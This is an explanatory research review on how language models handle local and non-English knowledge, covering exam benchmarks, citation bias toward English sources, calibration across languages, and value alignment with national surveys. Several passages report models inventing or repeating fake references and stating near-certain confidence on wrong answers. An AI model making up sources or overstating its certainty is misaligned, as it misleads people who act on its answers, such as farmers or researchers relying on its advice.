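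Iran is more relevant because it has a large research literature in Persian. Of its 7,175 questions, 16.8% were knowledge-dark, slightly more than average. The models did much better on Indonesian exams. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 87.2% of all the Indonesian questions correctly, including those that weren't about Indonesia. This suggests that it knows most of what Indonesian schools teach, but is little evidence of whether it knows about liming trials in Kalimantan.

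Some knowledge-dark questions may be faulty. Models that lacked a fact should guess right about a quarter of the time. On 16.6% of the Ghanaian questions, nearly half of the dark ones, the models did significantly worse than that. The models might share a misconception, but an error in the answer key or the translation would have the same effect. Another reason to suspect errors is that the best model scored only 31.7% on Galician questions, although Galician is very similar to Portuguese and Spanish.

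The definition also depends on which models are in the group. Most of the 23 were open models, many of them small. Four right answers out of 23 is only 17%, so a question could count as dark even if all four commercial models answered it correctly.

Exams also differ in difficulty. *INCLUDE-2.0* warns against using its scores to compare what models know about different countries, because each country's questions come from different exams. Ghana's high share is therefore good evidence that models fail on many Ghanaian exam questions, but weaker evidence that they know less about Ghana than about Iran.

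### Knowledge hidden by weak language skills

Suppose a model answers questions about Nepali festivals better in English than in Nepali. It may have learned more about the festivals from English text, or it may just be bad at Nepali. If it is bad at Nepali, it would also do worse in Nepali on chemistry questions.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these explanations. They tested 79 models in 13 languages besides English, using general questions and questions that require knowledge of a local culture. They put both sets to the models in English and in the local language, then calculated three gaps:

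GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on cultural questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap is meant to measure language skill alone, because answering a chemistry question, for example, doesn't require knowledge of Nepal. LocalGap measures both language skill and access to local knowledge. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap should therefore leave the part due to local knowledge.

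Raw percentages wouldn't work well for this, because the cultural questions may be harder than the general ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so they counted any difference between languages as a difference in the model's ability. The table gives the average gap for each group of languages, ordered from least to most available text data.

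| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the subtraction is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95, meaning the models lost much less by switching from English to the local language when the question was about local culture. If a model has a 75% chance of answering a general question correctly in English, a gap of −1.22 lowers its chance to about 47% in Telugu or Nepali. For a cultural question with the same 75% chance in English, a gap of −0.27 lowers it only to about 70%.

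KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that Zhang and colleagues highlight. They conclude that a model's poor results in a local language often come from weak language skills, which hide cultural knowledge it already has. If so, better language training could help the model use that knowledge. Results from models with strong language skills fit this explanation. The four commercial models and five smaller models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic answered most cultural questions better in the local language than in English.

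An earlier study, *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), found a similar problem with well-documented facts. It tested eight mostly small models on 49,280 questions about nine countries in seven languages. The questions covered the dates of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of national parks and UNESCO sites. The researchers took the items from lists on English Wikipedia and translated the questions from English, so none of the facts was hard to find in English.

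The models often did better in English than in the language of the country concerned. GPT-4 placed 97% of the national parks correctly in English but 60% in Chinese. Tanwar and colleagues also found that, of the facts about UNESCO sites that GPT-4 got right in at least one of the seven languages, it got 63% right in all seven. For Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, the figure was 2%. Mixtral could evidently use many facts in some languages but not in others.

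Several models did badly in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese but still knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain.

### Missing or hard to reach?

The knowledge-dark questions suggest that models lack some local facts, while Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have more local knowledge than their scores show. Both can be true of different facts. For example, a model might have learned nothing about a Ghanaian harvest rite, and might have learned about a Nepali festival but misinterpret a question about it written in Nepali.

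But the subtraction can't reliably tell these cases apart. A model that knows none of the facts in a set of cultural questions will guess, score about 25% in both languages, and have a LocalGap of zero. If its GlobalGap is −1.22, the subtraction gives 0 − (−1.22) = +1.22, so the model appears to have a lot of hidden local knowledge when it has none.

Zhang and colleagues kept only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions, so no model in their results was guessing throughout. But a model that knows only some of the facts would show a smaller version of the same error. The problem can be seen in *INCLUDE-2.0*, where Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 16.3 points lower in the original language than in English on region-agnostic questions, but only 5.9 points lower on region-embedded ones. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the local language an advantage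 of 10.4 points. But the model scored only 29.5% on region-embedded questions in the original language and 35.4% in English, both so close to guessing that there was little room for a gap.

Translation may also inflate KnowledgeGap. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages, and the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If every translation loses something, the general questions become harder in the local language and the cultural ones harder in English. A loss of 0.2 in each case would add 0.4 to KnowledgeGap. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions, and the researchers kept only the good translations, which should limit the effect. But even a correct translation can lose a cue, such as the familiar local name of a dish.

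*INCLUDE-2.0* allows a fairer check because all its questions were translated into English from other languages. GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points higher in the original language than in English on region-agnostic questions and 9.1 points higher on region-embedded ones, a difference of 6.4 points. For the four commercial models, this difference ranged from 5.2 to 7.9 points. All these scores were well above the 25% expected from guessing, so guessing can't explain much of the difference. This is fairly good evidence that these models recall some local facts better in the local language, though local customs may also be harder to translate than physics.

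Most of the open models did better in English, even on questions about a particular region. General difficulty with the original language seems to be the main reason. When Qwen 3-32B answered a region-specific question correctly in English, it got the original-language version wrong 32.7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for region-agnostic questions. This difference of 5.8 points was the largest for any model tested.

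Larger open models were more accurate, but there was no reliable sign that the gap between English and other languages narrowed with model size. Increasing model size alone may not fix poor access.

Neither study compared its questions with the models' training data, so neither can show whether a fact that models miss in both languages was absent from that data or just too rare for the models to learn. Researchers could check this for open models such as Olmo 3 by searching their training data.

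### Whose account do models give?

Multiple-choice questions show whether a model can recognise a right answer, but not what it writes when a user asks about a topic. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 models write about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They used 200 different requests for each topic, such as asking for an essay. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

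The researchers compared models using a measure of variety that ecologists apply to species. It gives the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's actual claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it scores about 2.6.

Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about topics from eight countries with those in the English and local-language editions of Wikipedia. These editions differ in content as well as language. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's Tim Cook, whose connection to the Russia–Ukraine war was mentioned only in Russian Wikipedia.

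For five of the eight countries, the models' answers contained a significantly wider range of claims from English Wikipedia than from the local-language edition. The difference wasn't significant for the other three.

All the requests were in English, so the results don't show that the models lacked the local accounts. A request in Russian might have produced claims from Russian sources. The researchers also chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which left out subjects that English sources barely cover. Still, someone who asks in English about another country will tend to get the English account, even when a different local one exists.

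Web search results made the models' answers more varied, but more so for some countries than others. The improvement was greater where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across countries. Wright and colleagues ran the searches from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. Search can make up for gaps in what a model has learned only if the search engine returns the local sources.

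### How often a fact appears

Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2022 that models recall a fact more reliably when more training documents mention it. Several studies cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* found that large models still did much worse on rare facts than on common ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of this research by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), lists specialist and cultural knowledge among the areas where models keep failing.

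Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of scholarship more directly than exams do. In *Predictable Confabulations*, they asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They checked whether each work existed and was relevant, and whether details such as its author and year were correct, then combined the results into a quality score from 0 to 1. They used the number of works about a topic in OpenAlex as a rough guide to how much training text covers that topic.

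In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to be higher on topics with more works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32 works. The researchers estimate that a model would need to be about 30 times as large to score 0.90 on the second topic.

They fitted a formula to the results of 16 open models:

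quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives a model with 70 billion parameters a quality of about 0.57 on a topic with a million works, but only 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. It accounts for 60% of the variation in quality, so other differences between models also affect it.

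When the smallest models couldn't recall a reference, they often made one up or repeated a famous one. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different dates. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. Even 806 citations is far more than most papers receive. Pradier and colleagues found that almost all references are to English documents, which puts papers in other languages at a further disadvantage. A model is therefore unlikely to recall the Kalimantan article by name, though it might still be able to state its finding.

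The study may overstate the effect of frequency. A model asked about climate change can name the ten most famous of more than a million works, but for rural school dropout it has to name ten of the 32 works in OpenAlex. The checking software also occasionally failed to confirm real papers, especially when the model got a detail wrong, and this probably happens more often with obscure papers. When compared with 301 human ratings, the software rejected 17 references that people had judged real and accepted none that they had judged fake.

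Smith and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they couldn't change how often a topic appeared in the training data. The evidence is consistent with an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, in which removing documents lowered accuracy. All the topics and references were in English, though, so the results can't show whether a topic with many papers in Indonesian and few in English behaves like a common topic or a rare one.

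### Does the language of a source affect whether models cite it?

An assistant with web search can cite the documents it finds instead of recalling references from memory. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested whether the language of those documents matters. They gave a model everyday questions with sets of relevant English web pages and had it write short reports citing those pages. After checking the citations, they kept 792 statements, each supported by one page.

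They then gave six open models each statement, along with the question and all the pages, and checked whether the model cited the correct page. Next, they translated only the correct page into one of eight other languages and repeated the test. The content stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the language or from flaws in the translation.

All six models did best when the right page was in English. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on average when the page was in Spanish, 9 in French and 24 in Swahili. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 85.9% in English to 67.3% in Swahili. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the size of the drop didn't depend much on translation quality.

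Besides preferring English, models can favor sources in the language of the question. When Ki and colleagues asked the questions in other languages, the models were often most accurate if the right page was in the same language as the question and the others were in English. An Indonesian agronomist who asks in Indonesian may therefore get better citations to Indonesian research than a foreign colleague who asks in English.

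In another experiment, the models had to choose which of two pages to cite for a statement. One page was relevant, and the other was on a related subject but didn't support the statement. The models cited the irrelevant page more often when it was in English and the relevant one was in another language than when both were in English.

The experiments used translated web pages about everyday questions and models much smaller than today's leading assistants. They also tested only documents supplied to the model, so they don't show which languages it would favour when listing references from memory. Research articles might produce a smaller effect because their titles and abstracts are often in English too. But if today's assistants show the same effect with research articles, one could find the Kalimantan article and still cite an English review that never mentions deep peat.

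## Are models overconfident about what they are missing?

Knowing little about a region is a different problem from answering confidently anyway. Suppose an assistant cites an English review to advise a farmer in Kalimantan to use less lime, and never mentions deep peat. It would do much less harm if it added that it had found no field trials from Kalimantan, because the farmer could then ask someone local before following the advice. In recent tests on local culture, models were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied. It is less clear that missing text caused this overconfidence, because post-training can also raise a model's confidence.

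### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

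Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 65 right, a gap of 25 points. It gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, a gap of 5 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 15 points.

ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. ECE also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always claims 95% confidence has an ECE of 5 points on a test where it gets 90% right, but 65 points on a test where it gets 30% right.

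### Hard questions from local sources

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Portuguese and English. Native speakers wrote the questions from sources in their own languages, such as encyclopedias, government websites, dictionaries and regional forums. Some sources were scholarly, including CyberLeninka, a Russian library of research papers. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

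The questions are deliberately hard. The researchers tried each one five times on three models, then revised or replaced some of those that the models usually answered correctly. As a result, models score lower than they would on typical questions from users, and their ECE is probably higher too.

The models answered in the language of the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. Human raters agreed with its grading on 98% of a sample of 600. The table shows results for six of the models, all since superseded. The scores for each language are the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so they penalise a model for declining to answer.

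| Model | Right | No answer | Wrong | English score | Indonesian score | Japanese score | Chinese score | Thai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 74.9 | 62.9 | 52.8 | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 58.8 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 60.5 | 43.1 | 34.9 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 62.1 | 48.5 | 35.5 | 43.9 | 51.0 |
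| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 58.4 | 61.3 | 42.0 | 11.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 10.1% | 64.9% | 39.8 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 30.3 | 22.5 |

Scores were often lower outside English, but the languages aren't directly comparable. The Japanese set, for instance, has more of the hardest questions. Subject usually mattered less than language. Across subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 66.1 on cultural products and symbols to 71.4 on beliefs and values.

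In a separate test, the models gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they gave a score above 90. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but that is generous for a gap of 34 points.

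These figures may not apply to the whole set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.9% right in the main test, so if it had reported 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 32.1. The confidence test may have used harder questions, or its prompt may have lowered accuracy. The prompt described each model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, which could have raised its confidence, although the prompt also included a warning against overstating knowledge.

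*MSQA* reports confidence for each model but not for each language or subject. It is therefore good evidence that models were overconfident about obscure local facts, but it can't show whether they were more overconfident in Thai than in English.

The researchers also asked each question up to 32 times. Models gave at least one right answer on far more questions than they answered correctly every time. Some of this gap is simple arithmetic, since a model with a 30% chance of being right each time has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts and almost no chance of getting all eight right. Someone who sees a single answer can't tell whether it was lucky, but software that compared several answers could use their disagreement as a warning.

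In one comparison, translating the questions into English raised accuracy from 21.1% to 25.5%, and adding web search results brought it to about 26% in either language. Search raised accuracy by 4–5 points for GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite, a model from ByteDance, but didn't improve it for DeepSeek V3.2. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether search made the models' confidence more realistic.

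### Overconfidence from the prompt language

As with accuracy, researchers can isolate the effect of language on confidence by asking the same general questions in several languages.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, compared the accuracy and confidence of 25 decision models in 14 languages. A decision model is a language model that gives a probability for each option on a list, such as whether a request is harmful. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower in other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. In Indonesian, the drops were 2.3 and 0.8.

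Small gaps like these can still matter when software uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept. If a developer sets a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English, the same threshold gives 93.4% in Indonesian and 90.0% in Tamil. The gap also varied by type of question. Confidence fell by about half as much as accuracy on knowledge questions, while both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning questions.

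The true effect may be somewhat larger, because language models translated 21% of the non-English questions and seem to have made them easier. On questions translated by people, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 models in seven languages on 1,000 questions that required no cultural knowledge. The models were best calibrated in English, although French was not significantly worse. On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigned to each option was the most reliable sign of its confidence, followed by agreement among ten answers. The percentages that models stated were the least reliable. *MSQA* relied on stated percentages, so some of the overconfidence it found may come from models being bad at putting a number on their uncertainty.

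Users usually see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than percentages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English, compared with 18% in Mandarin.

Post-training may explain part of this pattern. For *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on example answers in widely used languages, then tested them in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the examples didn't include, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. Averaged over all 42 languages, the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rose from 32.6% to 37.2% after one round of training, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.1 to 31.7 points. The effect was much weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE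 rose from 2.3 to 7.1.

Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain about each example answer, then reduced the Gemma model's ECE to 4.4 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The training still included no Yoruba, so a developer may be able to reduce overconfidence in a language without collecting more text in it, though the model would still lack the missing knowledge.

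### Overconfidence from the subject

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested open models in Korean on 938 questions about Korean culture. The best model got only 31.6% right, and the models' stated confidence in wrong answers was often close to 100%. The questions were deliberately hard, since at least one of four strong commercial models had failed each of them.

A model's confidence can depend very little on how much it knows. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 got 6.6% of the questions right and had an ECE of 92.2 points, while the 27-billion-parameter version got 28.3% right and had an ECE of 70.0. If both were overconfident throughout, adding each model's accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence, which was about 99% for the smaller model and 98% for the larger. The larger model was better calibrated almost entirely because it knew more.

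*MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested older models in five languages, varying both the language and the subject of the questions. On general questions, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error averaged 23.0 points in English and 41.1 in Thai. On questions about a particular country, accuracy and confidence estimates were best in that country's language, so English isn't always the safest language to ask in. However, GPT-4 wrote these questions, which probably left out the obscure facts that models are most likely to lack.

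Even within a single language, a model's calibration can depend on the subject. *RegioZH* (2026) tested whether a Chinese model, GLM, understood expressions from different Chinese-speaking regions. Its calibration depended strongly on the region, and it often gave high confidence to wrong interpretations. Lowering its confidence made it less overconfident but didn't correct any answers.

The effect of language seems to be a few points, while the gaps on local subjects are tens of points. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the language tests mostly used option probabilities on fairly easy questions, while the subject tests used stated percentages on very hard ones. A fair comparison would need local and general questions of equal difficulty, each asked in both languages, with the same measure of confidence.

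### Models that decline to answer

Some models are much more cautious. In *MSQA*, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 38.8% of the questions, compared with 17.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It got fewer questions right, but its wrong answers fell from 34.1% to 21.7%. That could be a good trade-off for someone who would act on the answers.

Chen and colleagues describe Opus 4.7's results in Chinese and Thai as a collapse, but they must be partly due to the model declining to answer some questions. If it had attempted every question in Chinese, Thai and Russian, its scores in those languages would imply about 276 wrong answers, but it gave only about 231 across all 11 languages. This caution doesn't seem to depend on how much text is available in a language, since Chinese has far more than Indonesian, in which the model scored 61.3.

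Ko and colleagues found a similar case when they translated their Korean questions into English. HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B, from the Korean company Naver, declined 6.1% of the questions in Korean but 44.9% in English. Its wrong answers fell from 62.3% to 46.6%, but its right answers also fell, from 31.6% to 8.5%. Much of the increase in declined questions came from trouble recalling in English what it could recall in Korean. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also declined much more often in English, but it got more answers right. Two other models still declined less than 2% of the questions. With its reasoning mode on, the Naver model declined only 0.6% of the English questions and got about 84% wrong.

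Studies of hallucination, in which a model invents or misstates facts, also disagree about whether it is more common in languages with less text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found more hallucination in the languages with less text, especially Icelandic. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covered 30 languages and found no clear link between the hallucination rate and how much text a language has online.

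Thoresen and Smart report the share of answers with at least one hallucination, while the larger study adjusts for answer length. Models wrote longer answers in widely used languages, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. Both studies also relied on software to detect hallucinations, and that software may be less accurate in rarer languages.

### Mistaking the English evidence for all the evidence

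A model could report the English research accurately and still mislead people if it presents that research as everything known. In Konno and colleagues' review of abandoned rice fields, for example, the English and Japanese studies showed opposite effects. A model that had learned only from the English studies might confidently report the wrong effect, and nothing in those studies would indicate that others were missing.

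Some tests come close to this situation. In one, *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English article contained the answer, commercial models usually found it whichever language the question was in. The three small open models found it 12 to 18 points less often when asked in English.

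The researchers then inserted a conflicting fact into the English article. The models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question, so a person asking in English would often get the altered fact, while one asking in Korean would get the original. A model can't always tell which source is right, but a good answer would mention the disagreement. If models treat research papers the same way, an English question about rice fields could get the English conclusion even when the model has also been given the Japanese studies.

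Assistants that search the web also search in languages other than English. In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 200 puzzles whose clues involve people or places with names recorded only in different languages. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7% of them. Only 5.8% of the errors came from searching solely in English or the language of the question. More errors came from searching in the wrong language or in only some of the right ones.

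However, these puzzles can't be solved in English, so a model has an obvious reason to keep looking. With a question about rice fields, it may stop at a plausible English answer. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) also found that research assistants became less accurate and worse calibrated when the evidence they needed was in other languages, even though they generally searched more.

Human experts can also overlook non-English research. *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models* reports that only 4% of the evidence in global assessments by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, was not in English. Even if a model summarises such an assessment perfectly, its summary will have the same gaps.

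No published test appears to measure a model's confidence on questions whose right answers depend on non-English research. *MSQA* drew some questions from scholarly sources but doesn't report results for them separately. *ResearchQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about scientific papers, covers only English and calls model behaviour on non-English scientific literature an open problem.

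Researchers could build such a test from reviews like Konno and colleagues', where adding studies in another language reversed the conclusion. They would ask models for the conclusion, how confident they are in it, and whether important evidence might exist in other languages. The rice-field review is in English, so a model could have learned the corrected answer from it. A better test would use new reviews whose results are not yet online.

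## Do models express different values in different languages?

Models express different values in different languages, but the differences vary by topic and depend heavily on how researchers ask. Switching to a country's language doesn't reliably bring a model's values closer to those of the people who live there. Even an assistant that gets the facts about swampland rice right and admits what it doesn't know could give a village in Kalimantan advice that reflects other people's priorities, such as recommending the larger harvest where most farmers would choose the more secure one.

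The value probes behind these findings cover subjects such as religion, immigration and work, but not scholarship. They can show which values a model expresses, but not whether missing research affects those values.

### Comparing models with national surveys

In the World Values Survey, people around the world answer the same questions about religion, politics, family and work. The latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Researchers can give a model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from each country's.

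Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on 144 questions. They had each model give a percentage for every possible answer, then calculated how much of the total would have to move from one answer to another, and how far, to match a country's real percentages.

Suppose a question has four options, from "very important" to "not at all important". A country's respondents split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, while the model gives 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. To match the country, 10% of the total has to move one step, from the first option to the second, and another 10% has to move two steps, to the third. The distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, and the score is

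score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1) = 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788), where 1 is a perfect match. China was among the six countries it matched least well. Other models, including GPT-4, showed a similar pattern.

Liu and colleagues then asked the models the same questions in eight other languages, using the survey's own versions, and compared their answers with those from ten countries where the survey had used only one language. Switching from English to the country's language raised the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. But in two thirds of these comparisons, the prompt also told the model to answer as someone from that country, and half of those prompts included examples of the country's survey results. The table gives average scores across the eight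 models for the simpler prompts.

| Prompt | Match with China | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Country's language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, answering as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Country's language, answering as someone from the country | 0.859 | 0.877 |

On average, changing the prompt's language improved a model's match with a country about as much as naming the country did. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was an exception. Its match with Germany rose from 0.883 to 0.913 when the English prompt named the country, but slipped to 0.880 when the prompt was in German and named no country.

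A study of newer models is less encouraging about language. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the same survey, covering seven languages and thirteen countries. They had each model choose a single answer and measured its distance from people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared that distance with the one for the model's ordinary English answer. If the English answer is 0.34 away from Egyptians' answers and the new answer is 0.30 away, the improvement is 0.04. A negative number means the model moved further away.

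| Model | Local language only | User says "I am from" the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

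Using the local language alone changed the models' answers, but mostly not toward those of its speakers. Naming the country usually helped, and asking for a prediction helped most. Even then, a large gap remained, with GPT-5.4's average distance falling from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of this gap is unavoidable because one answer can't match a divided population. If half a country chooses each extreme, any single answer is 0.5 away on average.

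The two teams may disagree about language because they asked their questions differently. Asking for percentages can lead a model to estimate what a population thinks, and a prompt in Chinese is a clue to which population. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for the option closest to the model's own view. Their result is probably the better guide to what people get when they simply write to an assistant in Arabic or Hindi, because that situation is closer to the one they tested. The teams also used different models and languages, and earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found no benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

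Predicting a country's answers is partly a test of knowledge. The models did best on religion, where large national differences are widely known, and worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust in institutions and overestimated India's. Asking it to predict a country's answers improved its match with Jordan much more than with Britain, Canada or the United States, where its English answers needed smaller and more selective changes. Wedgwood and colleagues warn that prompts of this kind can lead models to draw on stereotypes.

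Models built for a particular language had no advantage. When Jais, an Arabic-centred model with 8 billion parameters, was asked to predict the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, its answers moved 0.022 further from theirs, while GPT-5.4's moved 0.114 closer. Jais is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so this is a weak test of whether specialised training helps.

### When the format changes the answer

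A model's answers to a values questionnaire can change with the wording and format of the prompt, so they don't reveal a fixed set of opinions. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a range of open models 206 World Values Survey questions. They varied the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, by rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the letters attached to the options, and replacing the letters with numbers. Medium-sized models often changed their answers. Larger models were more consistent, but not enough for the researchers to recommend relying on a single prompt.

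Even the way software reads an answer can affect the results. Researchers often skip the written reply and look up the probability the model assigns to each option's letter. Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens, and counting one instead of the other could change more than half of the recorded answers.

Shen and colleagues worked only in English, but their results matter for comparisons between languages. A translated questionnaire has different wording and option labels, and sometimes a different word order. If small changes within English can alter a model's answers, some of the differences between its English and Chinese answers may come from the translation rather than from values.

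How a model generates its reply matters too. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), four small models answered 143 questions in English, German and Czech, with and without explaining their reasoning first. The models either always chose the most probable next token or picked at random among the likely ones, as most chatbots do. Libovický scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between each model's answers and a country's.

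Between real populations, this measure ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning and chose tokens at random, it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as another Western country. When the same model answered the same questions but always took the most probable token, it was 0.188 away, much further than Germany is from Iran.

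A model can also match a population's average answers while combining answers in ways that no real population would. People's opinions are correlated. Those who want religion to have a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers was correlated across repeated runs of a model and compared the pattern with that of human respondents. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure. The Mistral setup that closely matched Americans on average differed from them by 1.62 because its answers were too strongly correlated.

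The World Values Survey is itself an imperfect yardstick. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that models have very likely seen the survey's questions and published results during training. They also cite research by Alemán and Woods, which found that the survey's questions don't measure the same thing everywhere, so comparisons outside rich democracies are doubtful.

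These problems affect some conclusions more than others. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options or changed the examples in their prompts, the countries' scores hardly changed relative to one another, with correlations of at least 0.966. So it is fairly safe to say that a model is closer to the United States than to Egypt. A small improvement from changing the language is much less certain, because changing the format can produce a larger one.

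Survey answers may also poorly predict what a model will recommend. Shen and colleagues wrote scenarios to go with the survey questions. In one, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the person either agrees or proposes a nearby care facility. Each model rated both actions, and the team compared the ratings with the model's stated view on the importance of family. Across all the questions, the correlation between stated values and preferred actions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

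### Choosing what to do in a dilemma

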